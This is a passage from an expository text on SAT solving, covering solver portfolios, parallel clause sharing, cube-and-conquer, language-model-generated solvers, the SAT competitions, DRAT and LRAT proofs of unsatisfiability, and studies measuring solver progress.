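No solver is the fastest on every formula. Even a single solver's best restart interval depends on the kind of formula, and the differences between solvers with different designs are much larger. Users traditionally tried several solvers on a sample of similar formulas and kept the best one. In *SATzilla*, Xu, Hutter and colleagues (2008) proposed choosing a solver separately for each formula.

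### Predicting the fastest solver

The running times in this table, in seconds, are invented:

| Formula | Solver A | Solver B | Solver C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 900 | 400 |
| 2 | 800 | 20 | 300 |
| 3 | 700 | 600 | 50 |
| Total | 1,510 | 1,520 | 750 |

C is the best choice for someone who can use only one solver. A portfolio that always chose the fastest solver for each formula would need only 80 seconds in total. Even if it wrongly chose C for formula 2, it would need 360 seconds, less than half of C's total.

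SATzilla chooses a solver using features of the formula that it can compute quickly. Some describe the formula's size and shape, such as the ratio of clauses to variables, the number of clauses a typical variable appears in, and the balance between negated and unnegated literals. Others come from short test runs. SATzilla runs a few steps of DPLL to measure how many values each decision forces, and a brief local search to measure how close it gets to satisfying every clause. In an early version, the local search features were important for predicting the performance of most of the solvers, even though those solvers all used DPLL-style search.

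For each solver, SATzilla has a model that estimates the running time t from the features f₁, f₂ and so on:

$$\log t \approx w_0 + w_1 f_1 + w_2 f_2 + \dots$$

The weights w come from fitting the model to the solver's past running times. These range from a fraction of a second to hours, and the logarithm keeps the few longest runs from dominating the fit. SATzilla first runs one or two solvers for a short time to solve easy formulas. It then computes the features and runs the solver with the lowest predicted time. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as the ranking is right. If the model predicts 100 and 1,000 seconds for two solvers that actually take 10 and 5,000, it still picks the faster one.

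At the 2007 SAT competition, SATzilla won gold for random and for handmade formulas in the categories that mixed satisfiable and unsatisfiable ones. *SATzilla2012* (Xu, Hutter and colleagues, 2012) describes a later version that could choose among 31 solvers and no longer tried to predict their running times. Instead, a classifier for each pair of solvers voted for the one it predicted would be faster. Training penalized a wrong vote more heavily if it wasted more time.

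A portfolio of this kind can't solve a formula that none of its member solvers can solve, so it depends on other people to write better solvers. The SAT Competition now bans pure portfolios of solvers from different groups, except in its cloud track, according to its *Mandatory participation requirements for SAT solvers*.

### Sharing learned clauses

With enough processors, all the solvers can run side by side until one finishes, so there is no need to predict which will be fastest. In the invented example, three processors would need 80 seconds for the three formulas, or 240 processor-seconds in total. However, the satisfying assignment may change from run to run, depending on which solver finishes first. This is a drawback in scheduling, for example, where people need reproducible results. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* notes that some parallel solvers avoid this problem with an acceptable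 loss of speed.

The solvers can also share learned clauses. The formula implies every learned clause, so any other solver working on the same formula can add it. ManySAT, which won the parallel track of a 2008 contest, ran four copies of one solver with different restart and branching rules, and the copies shared clauses of up to eight literals. The first version of Plingeling, the parallel form of Lingeling, shared only clauses with a single literal, which fix a variable's value permanently.

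These limits are necessary because every imported clause takes up memory and slows propagation. If 800 solvers each learned 1,000 clauses a second and shared them all, each solver would receive almost 800,000 clauses a second. Short clauses are the safest to share because each rules out many assignments. LBD is less reliable for choosing clauses to share than it is within a single solver, because it counts decision levels on the trail of the solver that learned the clause, and the receiving solver has a different trail.

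Mallob, a system from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, runs on anything from one machine to thousands of cores. Its SAT engine, MallobSat, regularly collects the best clauses from all its solvers, removes duplicates and sends everyone a list of limited length. SAtRes' *MallobSat scores 1st in SAT Competition* (2025), by the group that develops it, describes a design with almost no variety among the solvers. Most of them are copies of Kissat that differ only in their random seeds and the first values they try, plus a few local searches. They also don't simplify the formula themselves, since separate programs do that beforehand. (A solver that had eliminated a variable on its own would have trouble with imported clauses that contain it.)

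This design solved 337 formulas in the 2025 parallel track, against 334 and 331 for the next two solvers, according to the official SAT Competition results. The margin is tiny, but a win for a design that uses near-identical solvers is still surprising. A parallel solver evidently doesn't need a diverse portfolio if sharing is good enough.

### Speed-ups and the number of cores

*Practical SAT Solving* (Iser and Schreiber, 2026) lists how much faster MallobSat was on 3,072 cores than a version of Kissat on one core. The formulas come from the 2021 competition, excluding those that the single core finished within a minute. The table shows five of the formula families.

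| Family | Answer | Formulas | Smallest speed-up | Median | Largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypertree decomposition | satisfiable | 10 | 3 | 6 | 13 |
| Cellular automata | unsatisfiable | 9 | 5 | 9 | 66 |
| Hamiltonian cycles | satisfiable | 13 | 4 | 21 | 42 |
| Circuit multiplication | satisfiable | 13 | 17 | 213 | 2,650 |
| Perfect matchings | unsatisfiable | 5 | 119 | 12,439 | 217,099 |

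If the work divided perfectly, every speed-up would be 3,072. Most are far lower, and in the first family 3,072 cores typically do the work of six. The largest speed-up, however, is about 70 times higher than perfect division would allow. MallobSat's advantage there can't come from the number of cores alone, because one core could imitate 3,072 by taking turns, which would take roughly 3,072 times as long. The sequential solver must have been using a poor method for those formulas.

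The 2026 competition gives a cruder comparison. SAtRes' *Our FLoC 2026* (2026) reports these results for the winners of three tracks:

| Cores | Time limit per formula | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5,000 s | 276 |
| 32 | 1,000 s | 300 |
| 800 | 200 s | 301 |

Mallob won both of the larger tracks, though it was the only qualified entrant in the 800-core track. With 25 times as many cores, it solved about the same number of formulas in a fifth of the time. This helps when speed matters, but it takes five times as much computing.

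Some of Mallob's success in 2026 also came from better preprocessing. Schreiber, Rigi-Luperti and colleagues added Satsuma, a program that looks for symmetries (*Mallob with Cascading Preprocessing in the SAT Competition 2026*, 2026). If a timetable has three identical rooms, for example, swapping two of them turns any solution into another solution and any failed attempt into another failure. Satsuma adds clauses that rule out most of these copies, simplifies the formula and looks for symmetries again. Mallob runs it before Kissat's variable elimination, which can hide symmetries. Mallob solved 300 formulas in the 32-core track, and the runner-up solved 282. The winner of the one-core track also combined Satsuma with Kissat.

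### Why CDCL is hard to parallelise

The obvious way to use two processors is to give one the case p = 1 and the other the case p = 0. This suits DPLL better than CDCL. DPLL would have searched the two branches separately anyway, but CDCL often doesn't need to search both, because a clause learned in one branch may settle the other.

Suppose the seven-clause formula with the extra clauses (x or v) and (x or not v), which CDCL refutes with two conflicts, is part of a larger formula. If two processors split the search on a variable p from an unrelated part, both have to go through the same two conflicts, so the second processor saves no time. Splitting on ten unrelated variables would make 1,024 processors repeat the same work. Sharing clauses reduces the duplication but takes time, and a solver may receive a clause it has already derived.

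Dividing the work inside a single search is no easier. In the first run on the seven-clause formula, b = 1 forced five values in a chain, and the solver could have set only y and z at the same time. Unit propagation is P-complete, so it is among the problems in P least likely to allow large parallel speed-ups. The solver also has to wait for the outcome of the last conflict before making its next decision, because the conflict changes the scores.

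Graphics processors (GPUs) make these difficulties worse. They get their speed from thousands of simple cores that apply the same instruction to neighbouring data, but CDCL jumps around in memory and processes each clause differently. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* concluded in 2023 that SAT solving had not yet benefited from massive parallelism, although programs that count satisfying assignments had run successfully on GPUs. Researchers have also used GPUs for supporting tasks, such as eliminating many independent variables at once or testing which shared clauses would have been useful to a given solver. Neural network verifiers benefit far more from GPUs because much of their work is matrix arithmetic.

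### Cube-and-conquer

Splitting can still work if the cases are well chosen. Cube-and-conquer chooses them with a look-ahead solver, which spends much more time on each decision than CDCL does. The look-ahead solver tries both values of a candidate variable, propagates after each, and measures how much the formula shrinks.

On the original seven-clause formula, trying x = 1 leads to a conflict in c4. The look-ahead solver therefore fixes x = 0, and propagation gives u = 1 and b = 0. Three clauses are left: (not y or not z or w), (not y or not w) and (a or w). Setting z to either value forces no other variable. But w = 1 forces y = 0, and together they satisfy every remaining clause, while w = 0 forces a = 1 and leaves only (not y or not z). So w is a better variable to split on than z.

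Solvers usually multiply the reductions in the two branches to get a variable's score. A variable that removes 10 clauses in each branch scores 100, and one that removes 30 in one branch and 1 in the other scores 30. The second variable would leave one branch almost as hard as the original problem.

The solver then splits each case again, until the cases look easy enough to solve. Each case is an AND of literals, called a cube, and together the cubes cover every possible assignment. Twenty rounds of splitting give 2²⁰ cubes, or about a million. CDCL solvers take the cubes as assumptions and work through them, on as many machines as are available, until they find a solution in one cube or show that none of the cubes has one.

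The two methods complement each other. Look-ahead is good at finding variables that matter to the whole formula, while VSIDS has little information at the start and then favours variables involved in the latest conflicts. Once a case is small, CDCL's speed and learned clauses matter more. The combination has been most successful on hard combinatorial problems, including the red and blue colouring of whole numbers.

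Cube-and-conquer did less well on the mixed formulas of the competitions. In the 2022 cloud track, Mallob solved 341 formulas, while Paracooba, which distributes cube-and-conquer over many machines, solved 221 (Balyo, Heule and colleagues, *SAT Competition 2022*, 2022). The two systems also differ in other ways, so cube-and-conquer may not explain the whole gap.

### From tuned settings to generated code

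A modern solver has dozens of numerical settings, such as how fast scores decay and how many clauses to delete. In the 2000s, researchers began to choose these with tuning programs, which try different settings on a set of training formulas and keep those that make the solver fastest. Tuning can only choose among options that a programmer has built in. SATenstein went further by assembling new solvers from parts of existing ones, but only for satisfiable formulas.

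Language models can write new rules, which removes that limit. In *AutoSAT*, Sun, Ye and colleagues applied GPT-4o to EasySAT, a CDCL solver of about 500 lines. They chose EasySAT because the model could read all its code at once, whereas Kissat is about 50 times as long. The model could rewrite nine functions, which control restarts, clause deletion, saved values and variable scores. One instance of the model suggested a change, another wrote the code, and a third sent back code that was faulty or changed nothing of substance. AutoSAT then ran the new solver on training formulas and kept it if it did at least as well as the best so far.

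Sun and colleagues repeated this for 19 families of formulas, making 60 requests for new code for each family. They used 70% of each family for training and the rest for testing. The resulting solvers beat MiniSat on 12 families and Kissat on 4, even after a tuning program had adjusted the settings of both. Each new solver was specialized for one family, whereas MiniSat and Kissat are general-purpose, but the tuning makes the comparison fairer.

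The score was PAR-2, the average running time with each unsolved formula counted as twice the time limit. With a limit of 5,000 seconds, a solver that solves nothing scores 10,000. On a family of Bitcoin mining formulas, EasySAT scored 10,000 in training with or without tuning, and the best AutoSAT version scored 1,758. On school timetabling, tuning alone cut the score from 1,856 to 989, and AutoSAT reduced it only slightly further, to 833.

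Some of the test sets are too small to show much. The "argumentation" family has 20 formulas, which leaves six for testing. Sun and colleagues tried two ways of searching for better code. On this family, the one with the better training score solved none of the six test formulas. The other scored 8,578, and its 14% improvement on EasySAT comes from one solved formula.

A successor, AutoModSAT, applied the idea to a more complex solver. Sun, Ye and colleagues (2025) report in *Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* a 40% improvement over the solver they started from and 30% over the best existing solvers.

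*Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness* (2025) describes SATLUTION, which let coding agents change a solver's entire code base. In each cycle the agents planned and wrote a change, then received the results on the 2024 competition benchmark. The evolved solvers eventually beat the 2024 and 2025 competition winners on that benchmark, but this is weak evidence because the agents had been optimising for those formulas. The solvers also beat the 2025 winners on the 2025 formulas, which is more impressive.

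Optimising for speed can favour incorrect solvers. A solver that wrongly skips half the cases is fast, and it still gives the right answer on unsatisfiable formulas. *A Survey on LLM-Integrated Hardware Design Verification* (2026) stresses that changes to generated code must preserve correctness, in addition to the code compiling and running. SATLUTION checked every new version automatically and dropped those that failed.

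Sun and colleagues had found that GPT-4o couldn't write a competitive solver from scratch. Newer agents can, at least in a limited setting. *LLM2SMT* (2026) describes an agent that wrote a solver for SMT, an extension of SAT in which formulas can also contain statements about things such as numbers or functions. The solver handled only one kind of these statements, but on that kind it solved nearly as many benchmarks as the established solvers z3 and cvc5. The hardest part for the agent was producing proofs that a separate checker would accept, which took a lot of human help and still failed on some problems. In *The Case for Automated Hyperspecialization* (2026), agents build a new SAT solver for every workload. A company that checks the same kind of circuit every day, for example, gains little from a solver that also handles timetabling well.

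### AI-tuned solvers in competition

AE-Kissat-MAB, whose developers used language models to improve an existing solver, took first place on satisfiable formulas in the main track in 2025. In 2026 the organisers put such solvers into separate categories. SAT Competition's *Competition Tracks* lists an award for the best AI-tuned and AI-generated solver in each track and excludes these solvers from the regular prizes.

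The competition attracted 45 teams, according to 机器之心's *LLM For Algorithm Design，华为联合团队斩获SAT 2026大赛AI赛道冠军* (2026), a promotional article from a Chinese technology outlet. According to the same article, an AI-tuned solver could win an award only if it beat the best conventional one, but the official description of the tracks doesn't mention this condition. A team from Huawei and Huazhong University of Science and Technology won the AI award for satisfiable formulas in the parallel track. Their system used language models to propose changes throughout the solver's code, tested each version, and recorded which changes worked on which kinds of formulas.

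If the condition applied, the Huawei solver outperformed every conventional parallel solver on satisfiable formulas. Mallob won the regular prizes for unsatisfiable formulas and for the parallel track as a whole. Schreiber and colleagues state that no AI tuned their code and no autonomous AI wrote any of it.

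## How progress was organised, checked and measured

The current series of SAT solver contests began in 2002, and its 2026 contest gave AI-tuned solvers their own awards. Researchers had agreed on a standard way to write formulas before the series began, which made the rest of the work easier.

### A common format and a yearly contest

In 1993 the research centre DIMACS ran a programming challenge that introduced a plain text format for CNF formulas. Each variable gets a number, a minus sign marks negation, and a 0 ends the clause. If we number x, y, z, w, u, a and b from 1 to 7, the seven-clause formula looks like this:

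```
p cnf 7 7
-1 2 0
-1 3 0
-2 -3 4 0
-2 -4 0
1 5 0
-5 -7 0
6 4 0
```

The first line gives the number of variables and the number of clauses. Solvers still read this format, so an engineer can replace one solver with another without changing the program that produces the formulas, and a researcher can run a new solver on formulas from the 1990s.

Besides the DIMACS challenge, there had been contests in Paderborn in 1992 and Beijing in 1996, but yearly events started only in 2002. *The SAT2002 Competition* (Simon, Le Berre and Hirsch, 2002) describes the first, which had about 30 solvers and 2,300 formulas and took more than two years of processor time. Simon alone received and ran the entries, which allowed his fellow organiser Hirsch to compete. The organisers also renamed the literals and reordered the clauses of newly submitted formulas, which made them hard for a solver to recognise.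 To win, a solver had to solve formulas from as many different series as possible. Speed was only the last tie-breaker, and the organisers never needed it.

Most of the entrants had little in common with today's solvers. According to *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, only 4 of 19 used CDCL, though a chart by the organisers shows 5 of 25. The paper also reports that many crashed, for example on formulas with very long clauses. BerkMin's separate engine for large formulas crashed under Linux. Solvers became more robust within a year, partly because developers could now download test formulas along with the expected answers. The largest formulas also grew, from 215 variables at the first contest to 13.8 million in the 2014 application track, according to Fichte (2026) in *Modern SAT Solving*.

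### MiniSat and the open-source rule

Many early solvers were closed source. The competition rules changed this by requiring winners to open their code for research, as Järvisalo, Le Berre and colleagues explain in *The International SAT Solver Competitions*. The organisers also published all the formulas and every solver's output on each one.

MiniSat, which appeared in 2003, probably did as much as the rule. Niklas Eén and Niklas Sörensson wrote it to help newcomers, and the first version had just over 600 lines of code but included clause learning, watched literals and VSIDS. Someone with an idea about restarts could now change a few lines of a good solver instead of spending a year writing a mediocre one. The competition later added a "MiniSat hack" track, which accepted only small modifications of MiniSat and attracted students.

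Many of the winning solvers were built on other people's code. *The SAT Museum* (Biere, Fleury and colleagues, 2023) traces much of this history. MiniSat with the SatELite preprocessor won in 2005. Glucose, which started as a modified MiniSat, won in 2011 and 2012. The MapleSAT series grew out of Glucose and won every year from 2016 to 2018, with a changing group of developers. Kissat, a new program, won in 2020. A modified Kissat won in 2021, and a modification of that version won in 2022.

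### Did the competitions cause the progress?

Järvisalo and colleagues write that the competitions contributed significantly to the fast progress of solvers. They organised the competitions, so one would expect them to hold this view. The solvers' family tree is decent evidence for a weaker claim, that open code let improvements accumulate, for example by allowing the 2022 winner to build on the 2021 winner.

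GRASP, relsat and Chaff all came out before the yearly competitions began, so the competitions can't explain the largest change in method. A good paper could spread ideas without open code. Limmat, the 2002 winner, followed Chaff's ideas when nobody outside Chaff's team could get its source code.

Industrial demand is the obvious rival explanation, since chip companies had good reasons to want faster solvers even without competition awards. Simon and colleagues describe Chaff as designed from the beginning for formulas with more than 100,000 variables, mostly from bounded model checking. IBM and other companies supplied verification problems for the 2002 competition, and Intel later entered its own solver several times.

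Funding may also have contributed, since science foundations in Europe and the United States paid for much of the research, including several of the studies in this section. All these influences grew over the same years and reinforced each other. Companies supplied formulas for the competitions, and the competitions gave academics a reason to work on those formulas. No comparable SAT community went without competitions, so nobody can say how much slower progress would have been without them.

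### Why "unsatisfiable" needs a proof

The 2002 rules required a solver that answered "satisfiable" to print an assignment, which is easy to check, but they required no evidence for an answer of "unsatisfiable". The organisers could detect a wrong "unsatisfiable" answer only if they already knew a solution or another solver found one. A solver called lsat was caught this way and lost its official place because of a bug, although a corrected version easily solved some of the hardest handmade formulas.

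Comparing solvers' answers failed as a check if only one solver finished a formula or if several made the same mistake. This is a problem because "unsatisfiable" is the answer that matters most to an engineer. It means the chip has no bug of the kind in question, and if it's wrong, the chip goes into production with the bug.

CDCL solvers turn out to produce most of a proof anyway, in the form of their learned clauses. On the seven-clause formula, the solver learned "not x". To check this clause, a separate program assumes the opposite, x = 1, and runs unit propagation:

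- c1 (not x or y) forces y = 1.
- c2 (not x or z) forces z = 1.
- c3 (not y or not z or w) forces w = 1.
- c4 (not y or not w) is now false.

Setting x = 1 leads to a conflict, so the formula implies "not x". The check doesn't depend on which decisions the solver made, or in what order.

The same check works for every clause that conflict analysis produces. If all the literals of a learned clause are false, the reason clauses used in the analysis become unit one after another, in trail order, and the original conflict recurs. Once the checker has accepted a clause, it can use it to check later ones.

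The seven-clause formula is satisfiable, so a complete proof needs the version with the extra clauses (x or v) and (x or not v). With v as variable 8, the proof has two lines:

```
-1 0
0
```

The first line is "not x", and the second is the empty clause. To check the second line, the program takes x = 0 from the first, gets v = 1 from (x or v), and finds (x or not v) false.

Solvers in the early 2000s could already record their resolution steps, but *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* notes that this required invasive changes to the solver and produced enormous files. Adding code to print each clause when the solver learns it takes just a few lines, but it shifts work to the checker, which has to repeat the propagation.

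### What DRAT and LRAT add

DRAT, the format that became standard in the 2010s, stands for "deletion and resolution asymmetric tautology". When the solver deletes a clause, it writes a line starting with "d", and the checker drops the clause too. Without these deletions, the checker would have to propagate through every clause the solver ever learned.

The rest of the name refers to a rule for adding clauses that the formula does not imply. Solvers need this because some simplifications change the set of solutions. For example, a solver may introduce a new variable g to stand for "a and b", using the three clauses of an AND gate:

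(not g or a), (not g or b), (g or not a or not b)

The old formula doesn't contain g, so it can't imply any of these. But adding them is harmless, because any solution of the old formula becomes a solution of the new one if we give g the right value.

To test a literal l in a new clause, the checker resolves the clause with every existing clause that contains "not l". DRAT accepts the new clause if, for at least one choice of l, every result is always true or passes the unit propagation check. For (not g or a) and (not g or b), l is "not g", and no existing clause contains g, so there is nothing to test. For the third clause, (g or not a or not b), l is g. Resolving it with the first two clauses gives (a or not a or not b) and (b or not a or not b), which are both always true.

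To see why the rule is safe, suppose an assignment satisfies the formula but makes the new clause false. Change it so that l is true. The new clause is now true, and the only old clauses at risk are those that contain "not l". The formula implies the result of resolving each of them with the new clause. Since the rest of the new clause is false, the rest of the old clause must be true, so it survives the change. A satisfiable formula therefore stays satisfiable. (This is nearly the argument that justified Davis and Putnam's elimination of variables.)

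According to an abstract in EasyChair's *POS-18*, a collection of 2018 workshop papers, the leading checkers for the DRAT proof format accept a different class of proofs from the one in the original definition. This difference can affect whether a proof that a solver produces in practice counts as correct.

Checking a DRAT proof can take longer than solving the formula, because the checker has to search for the clauses that become unit. LRAT, which dates from 2017, removes the search by numbering the clauses and listing the ones to use, in order. If the nine clauses of the example have the numbers 1 to 9, the LRAT proof is:

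```
10 -1 0 1 2 3 4 0
11 0 10 8 9 0
```

Clause 10 is "not x", and the checker can confirm it by going through clauses 1, 2, 3 and 4. Clause 11 is the empty clause, which follows from clauses 10, 8 and 9. A checker for this format needs no watched literals or other clever data structures, and it is simple enough that people have written LRAT checkers in languages such as Lean and proved them correct. Originally, a separate tool converted DRAT proofs to LRAT, and it still had to do the slow search once. In 2023 Florian Pollitt, Mathias Fleury and Armin Biere made CaDiCaL write LRAT directly, and checking then took less time than solving.

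The competitions adopted proofs gradually. Allen Van Gelder ran special tracks for them several times before 2012. From 2013 the organisers held tracks in which an unsatisfiable answer counted only if it came with a proof, and from 2016 they applied the same rule to the main track. Solvers can produce proofs even for large formulas. *Seeking Practical CDCL Insights from Theoretical SAT Benchmarks* (Elffers, Giráldez Cru et al., 2018) cites a formula from the 2017 competition with 8.9 million variables and 32 million clauses, for which a solver produced a checkable proof of unsatisfiability in a little over an hour. Proofs also make it safer to use code written by language models, as in the AI-tuned solvers. Developers of neural network verifiers have begun to produce certificates too.

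### Proofs that no one can read

The best-known proof of this kind settled the Boolean Pythagorean triples problem, which asks whether the positive whole numbers can be coloured red and blue so that no Pythagorean triple is all one colour. In 2016 Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek gave each number a variable, true for red and false for blue. Each triple needs two clauses. For 3, 4 and 5, (x₃ or x₄ or x₅) rules out all three being blue, and (not x₃ or not x₄ or not x₅) rules out all three being red.

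The numbers up to 7,824 have a valid colouring, but including 7,825 makes one impossible. The colouring is easy to check. To prove that none exists up to 7,825, cube-and-conquer took about two days on 800 processor cores and produced a DRAT proof of almost 200 terabytes. *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT* compares this to the Hubble Space Telescope, which collected less data in about 20 years. Heule, Kullmann and Marek published a compressed version of 68 gigabytes, from which others can reconstruct the proof and check it.

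A year later, Heule solved a similar problem about sums. With five colours, one can colour the numbers from 1 to 160 so that a, b and a + b never all have the same colour, but this is impossible for the numbers from 1 to 161. The proof took up two petabytes, ten times as much as the earlier one, and was accepted by a checker that had itself been proved correct.

A certificate verifies only the result about the formula. If someone forgets a clause or mistypes a triple while translating the problem, the checker will still accept a valid proof about the wrong formula. A team used Lean to prove that the translation was also correct for a recent result in geometry, which states that any 30 points in the plane with no three on a line include the corners of an empty convex hexagon.

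### Old solvers on new computers

Computers became much faster during the same decades, which may explain the progress in SAT solving. *A Time Leap Challenge for SAT-Solving* (Fichte, Hecher and Szeider, 2020) tested this by running three old solvers and three new ones on both a 1999 computer, with a 467 MHz Pentium III processor, and a 2019 computer. The test used 200 formulas, with a limit of 900 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory for each.

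| Solver | Solved on the 1999 computer | Solved on the 2019 computer |
|---|---|---|
| GRASP (1996) | 73 | 76 |
| zChaff (2001) | 48 | 71 |
| siege (2003) | 37 | 93 |
| Glucose (2016) | 106 | 188 |
| CaDiCaL (2019) | 98 | 190 |
| MapleSAT (2019) | 77 | 195 |

On average, new solvers on the old computer solved 94 formulas, and old solvers on the new computer solved 80. But the three solvers in each group solved 124 different formulas between them. Fichte and colleagues reported a slight advantage for the new solvers but "no clear winner", and concluded that better algorithms had mattered at least as much as better hardware.

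Three years later, *The Silent (R)evolution of SAT*, which all three of them co-wrote, cited the same experiment as confirmation that "algorithmic progress dominates". The counts don't support that. Old solvers on the old computer solved an average of 53 formulas. The new computer alone added 27 and the new solvers alone added 41, but together they added 138, about twice the sum of the separate gains. About half of the improvement therefore needed both. New solvers may depend partly on modern hardware, because developers tune them on the machines they have. MapleSAT, the best solver on the new computer, did worse on the old computer than siege did on the new one, and Fichte and colleagues had no good explanation.

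They also ran a set of solvers that Donald Knuth had written in the same style and without hardware tricks, which makes the comparison of algorithms cleaner. On the 2019 computer, Knuth's DPLL solver solved 4 formulas and his CDCL solver solved 98. Twenty years of hardware improvements did not help plain DPLL, which had solved 6 on the old computer. But with a preprocessor that simplified the formulas first, DPLL solved 45 on the new computer, more than the 31 that CDCL solved on the old one.

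Fichte and colleagues had to leave out recent competition formulas that were too large for the old computer. Modern solvers and modern machines might have shown a bigger advantage on those formulas, which limits what one can conclude from the test.

A more serious problem is that the solvers' answers were not checked, and some were wrong, which is why Biere and colleagues call the experiment "bogus". On one unsatisfiable formula, zChaff answered "satisfiable" within a tenth of a second, without making a single decision, and GRASP gave the same wrong answer. Biere and colleagues found nine such discrepancies for the old solvers on new hardware, and seven for the new solvers on another old machine, a Sun. They argue that correcting for these would make the new solvers look much better, but they give no corrected totals. If they are right, the stronger wording might be closer to the truth than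 the published counts suggest.

### The SAT Museum

Biere and colleagues ran 24 historical solvers, mostly competition winners, on the same hardware from 2016. They first repaired the old programs so that they would compile and give correct answers. Some of the code was hard to find, so they had to ask the original developers to search their old computers. The tests used 2,000 formulas from six competitions between 2002 and 2022, with a time limit of 5,000 seconds.

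"The SAT Museum" responds to an argument by Karem Sakallah and João Marques-Silva, the creators of GRASP, that SAT solving had seen no major breakthrough in almost two decades. In its results, a solver from 2019 or later came first on each of the six sets of formulas, and last place always went to either GRASP or Boehm1, the DPLL solver that had won in 1992. The order in between is mostly chronological, with some exceptions, such as Boehm1 ranking above Chaff on the formulas from 2020 and 2021.

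Solvers improved in jumps, with little change in most years. The first large jump came with preprocessing in about 2005. The second came in 2016 on older formulas but in 2019 on formulas from 2021 and 2022. Biere and colleagues attribute the second jump to a combination of local search, new ways of choosing the variables' saved values, and more aggressive variable elimination. Their study wasn't designed to separate these causes, and they list doing so as future work.

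All four had entered or organised the competitions, which they acknowledge as a threat to their conclusions. A second threat is that developers tune their solvers on formulas from past competitions. The 2022 winner did better than the 2021 winner on the 2021 formulas, which its developers could have tuned it on, but ranked slightly behind on the new 2022 formulas. Tuning can't explain the whole trend, though, because developers are unlikely to still be tuning solvers for the 2002 formulas.

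Results from outside the competitions are more mixed. Biere and colleagues mention a study of bit-vector problems (arithmetic on fixed-length binary numbers) that found improvements over MiniSat, but the ranking didn't match the competition's, and the second-best solver finished seventh. In another study, winners from 2016 to 2020 were hardly better than MiniSat at solving long series of related formulas for optimisation problems, except in two families. A later study of a different task that also involves solving many related formulas found CaDiCaL far ahead of MiniSat. Solvers therefore seem to have kept improving after Chaff, but people who use them in unusual ways may have noticed less improvement.

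### Switching techniques off

The SAT Museum compares whole programs, which differ in many ways at once. Removing one technique from a solver and leaving the rest alone can show what that technique contributes. Katebi, Sakallah and Marques-Silva (2011) did this with MiniSat in *Empirical Study of the Anatomy of Modern SAT Solvers*, using 1,000 formulas from 12 application areas. They ran each version on ten shuffled copies of every formula, with a limit of 1,000 seconds.

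| Version of MiniSat | Runs solved, out of 10,000 | Lost |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 9,068 | |
| Without restarts | 8,653 | 415 |
| Counters instead of watched literals | 8,409 | 659 |
| GRASP's branching rule instead of VSIDS | 6,932 | 2,136 |
| Without clause learning | 4,837 | 4,231 |

Clause learning comes first by a wide margin, followed by branching, watched literals and restarts. The version without learning also backtracked one decision at a time, so the last row reflects the loss of both learning and backjumping. Bayardo and Schrag had separated the two in relsat and found that learning helped more. *An Experimental Study of Satisfiability Search Heuristics*, by Sakallah, Aloul and Marques-Silva, had also found that clauses learned from conflicts generally reduced search time more than extra clauses derived in advance.

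The order differs between types of formula. On formulas from code-breaking, MiniSat solved 237 of 300 runs with all its techniques, 52 without learning and 22 without VSIDS. On formulas from testing chips for manufacturing faults, it solved 965 of 1,000 runs even without learning. These formulas had been the main test of GRASP, and by 2011 they were easy for almost any solver.

The losses can't be added up, either, because the techniques depend on each other. Watched literals save the most time on long learned clauses, so they would matter much less in a solver without clause learning. Watched literals also affect only speed, so a count of solved formulas can understate their benefit. A solver that takes three times as long on every formula may still finish most of them within 1,000 seconds.

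The measured benefit of VSIDS depends on which branching rule replaces it. MiniSat solved 7,325 runs when it chose variables at random, more than it solved with GRASP's rule. VSIDS therefore adds 1,743 solved runs over random choice, compared with 2,136 over GRASP's rule, and still ranks second. Katebi and colleagues found the result surprising, especially since GRASP's rule solved 477 runs that random choice did not.

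Smaller refinements had small effects. MiniSat succeeded in 71 fewer runs when it did not shorten its learned clauses, and in 150 fewer when it did not save the variables' values.

Elffers and colleagues ran a much larger experiment on a very different kind of formula. They added switches to Glucose and tested more than 650 combinations of settings, which took hundreds of years of computing time. Their formulas were artificial and all unsatisfiable, and came in nine families, typically with 30 to 50 formulas of increasing size. Every formula had a short resolution proof, so a solver that failed on one had searched badly.

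The two studies agree about clause learning. Some researchers had suspected that clause learning helps mainly by updating the variable scores, and that a solver might do almost as well if it discarded the learned clauses. Elffers and colleagues tested this with a version that analysed its conflicts and updated the scores but didn't keep the clauses. It performed very badly on formulas that have short proofs only if the solver can reuse derived clauses. It sometimes did reasonably well on formulas with short tree-like proofs, which DPLL can also find.

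The two studies differ most on restarts. In MiniSat, restarts helped least of the four techniques, and on formulas about term rewriting the solver completed more runs without them (446 instead of 420). Across all 12 areas, they helped more on satisfiable formulas, adding 303 solved runs, than on unsatisfiable ones, where they added 112. Elffers and colleagues found frequent restarts crucial for some of their families, even though all their formulas were unsatisfiable. For another family, about groups of mutually connected points in a network, the solver needed restarts switched off completely, and they couldn't explain why.

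Saved values, similarly, made little difference to MiniSat on formulas from applications but were the decisive setting for some of the artificial families. Choosing variables at random had reduced the number of runs MiniSat solved by less than a fifth, but it was a terrible option on the artificial formulas. Even the rate at which the VSIDS scores decay mattered. One family was very easy with fast decay and impossible with slow decay, while others were easier to solve with slow decay.

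The MiniSat experiment is more relevant to the question of what made solvers practical, because its formulas came from practical problems. The artificial formulas are better for showing that a technique can be essential even if its average effect is small. Elffers and colleagues didn't vary the method of unit propagation, so only the MiniSat experiment supports ranking watched literals third.

Preprocessing is missing from the ranking. Katebi and colleagues didn't switch it off, and Elffers and colleagues saw almost no effect from it, as they had expected. It works best when it can recover structure hidden by the translation into clauses, and the formulas Elffers and colleagues used had no such structure. Formulas from circuits have a lot of this hidden structure, and preprocessing coincided with the first big jump in the SAT Museum, so it may well rank above restarts on industrial formulas.

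## Why practical formulas are often easy, and which stay hard

Switching off clause learning shows how much it contributes, but not why a solver that uses it can handle a formula with a million variables. If the formula is unsatisfiable, the solver can answer quickly only if a short resolution proof exists and the solver finds it. Theorists understand both conditions well in the worst case. Several properties of industrial formulas have seemed to explain why they so often meet these conditions, but the reason is still unclear.

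### Tree-like and general proofs

When DPLL reports that a formula is unsatisfiable, it has in effect produced a resolution proof. Each branch of the search ends at a clause whose literals are all false. If both values of a decision variable x fail, resolving the two clauses that explain the failures removes x and gives a clause that is false under the assignments made before x. (If one of the two doesn't contain x, it is already such a clause, and no resolution is needed.) Repeating this back to the first decision gives the empty clause. The proof is tree-like because it uses each derived clause only once.

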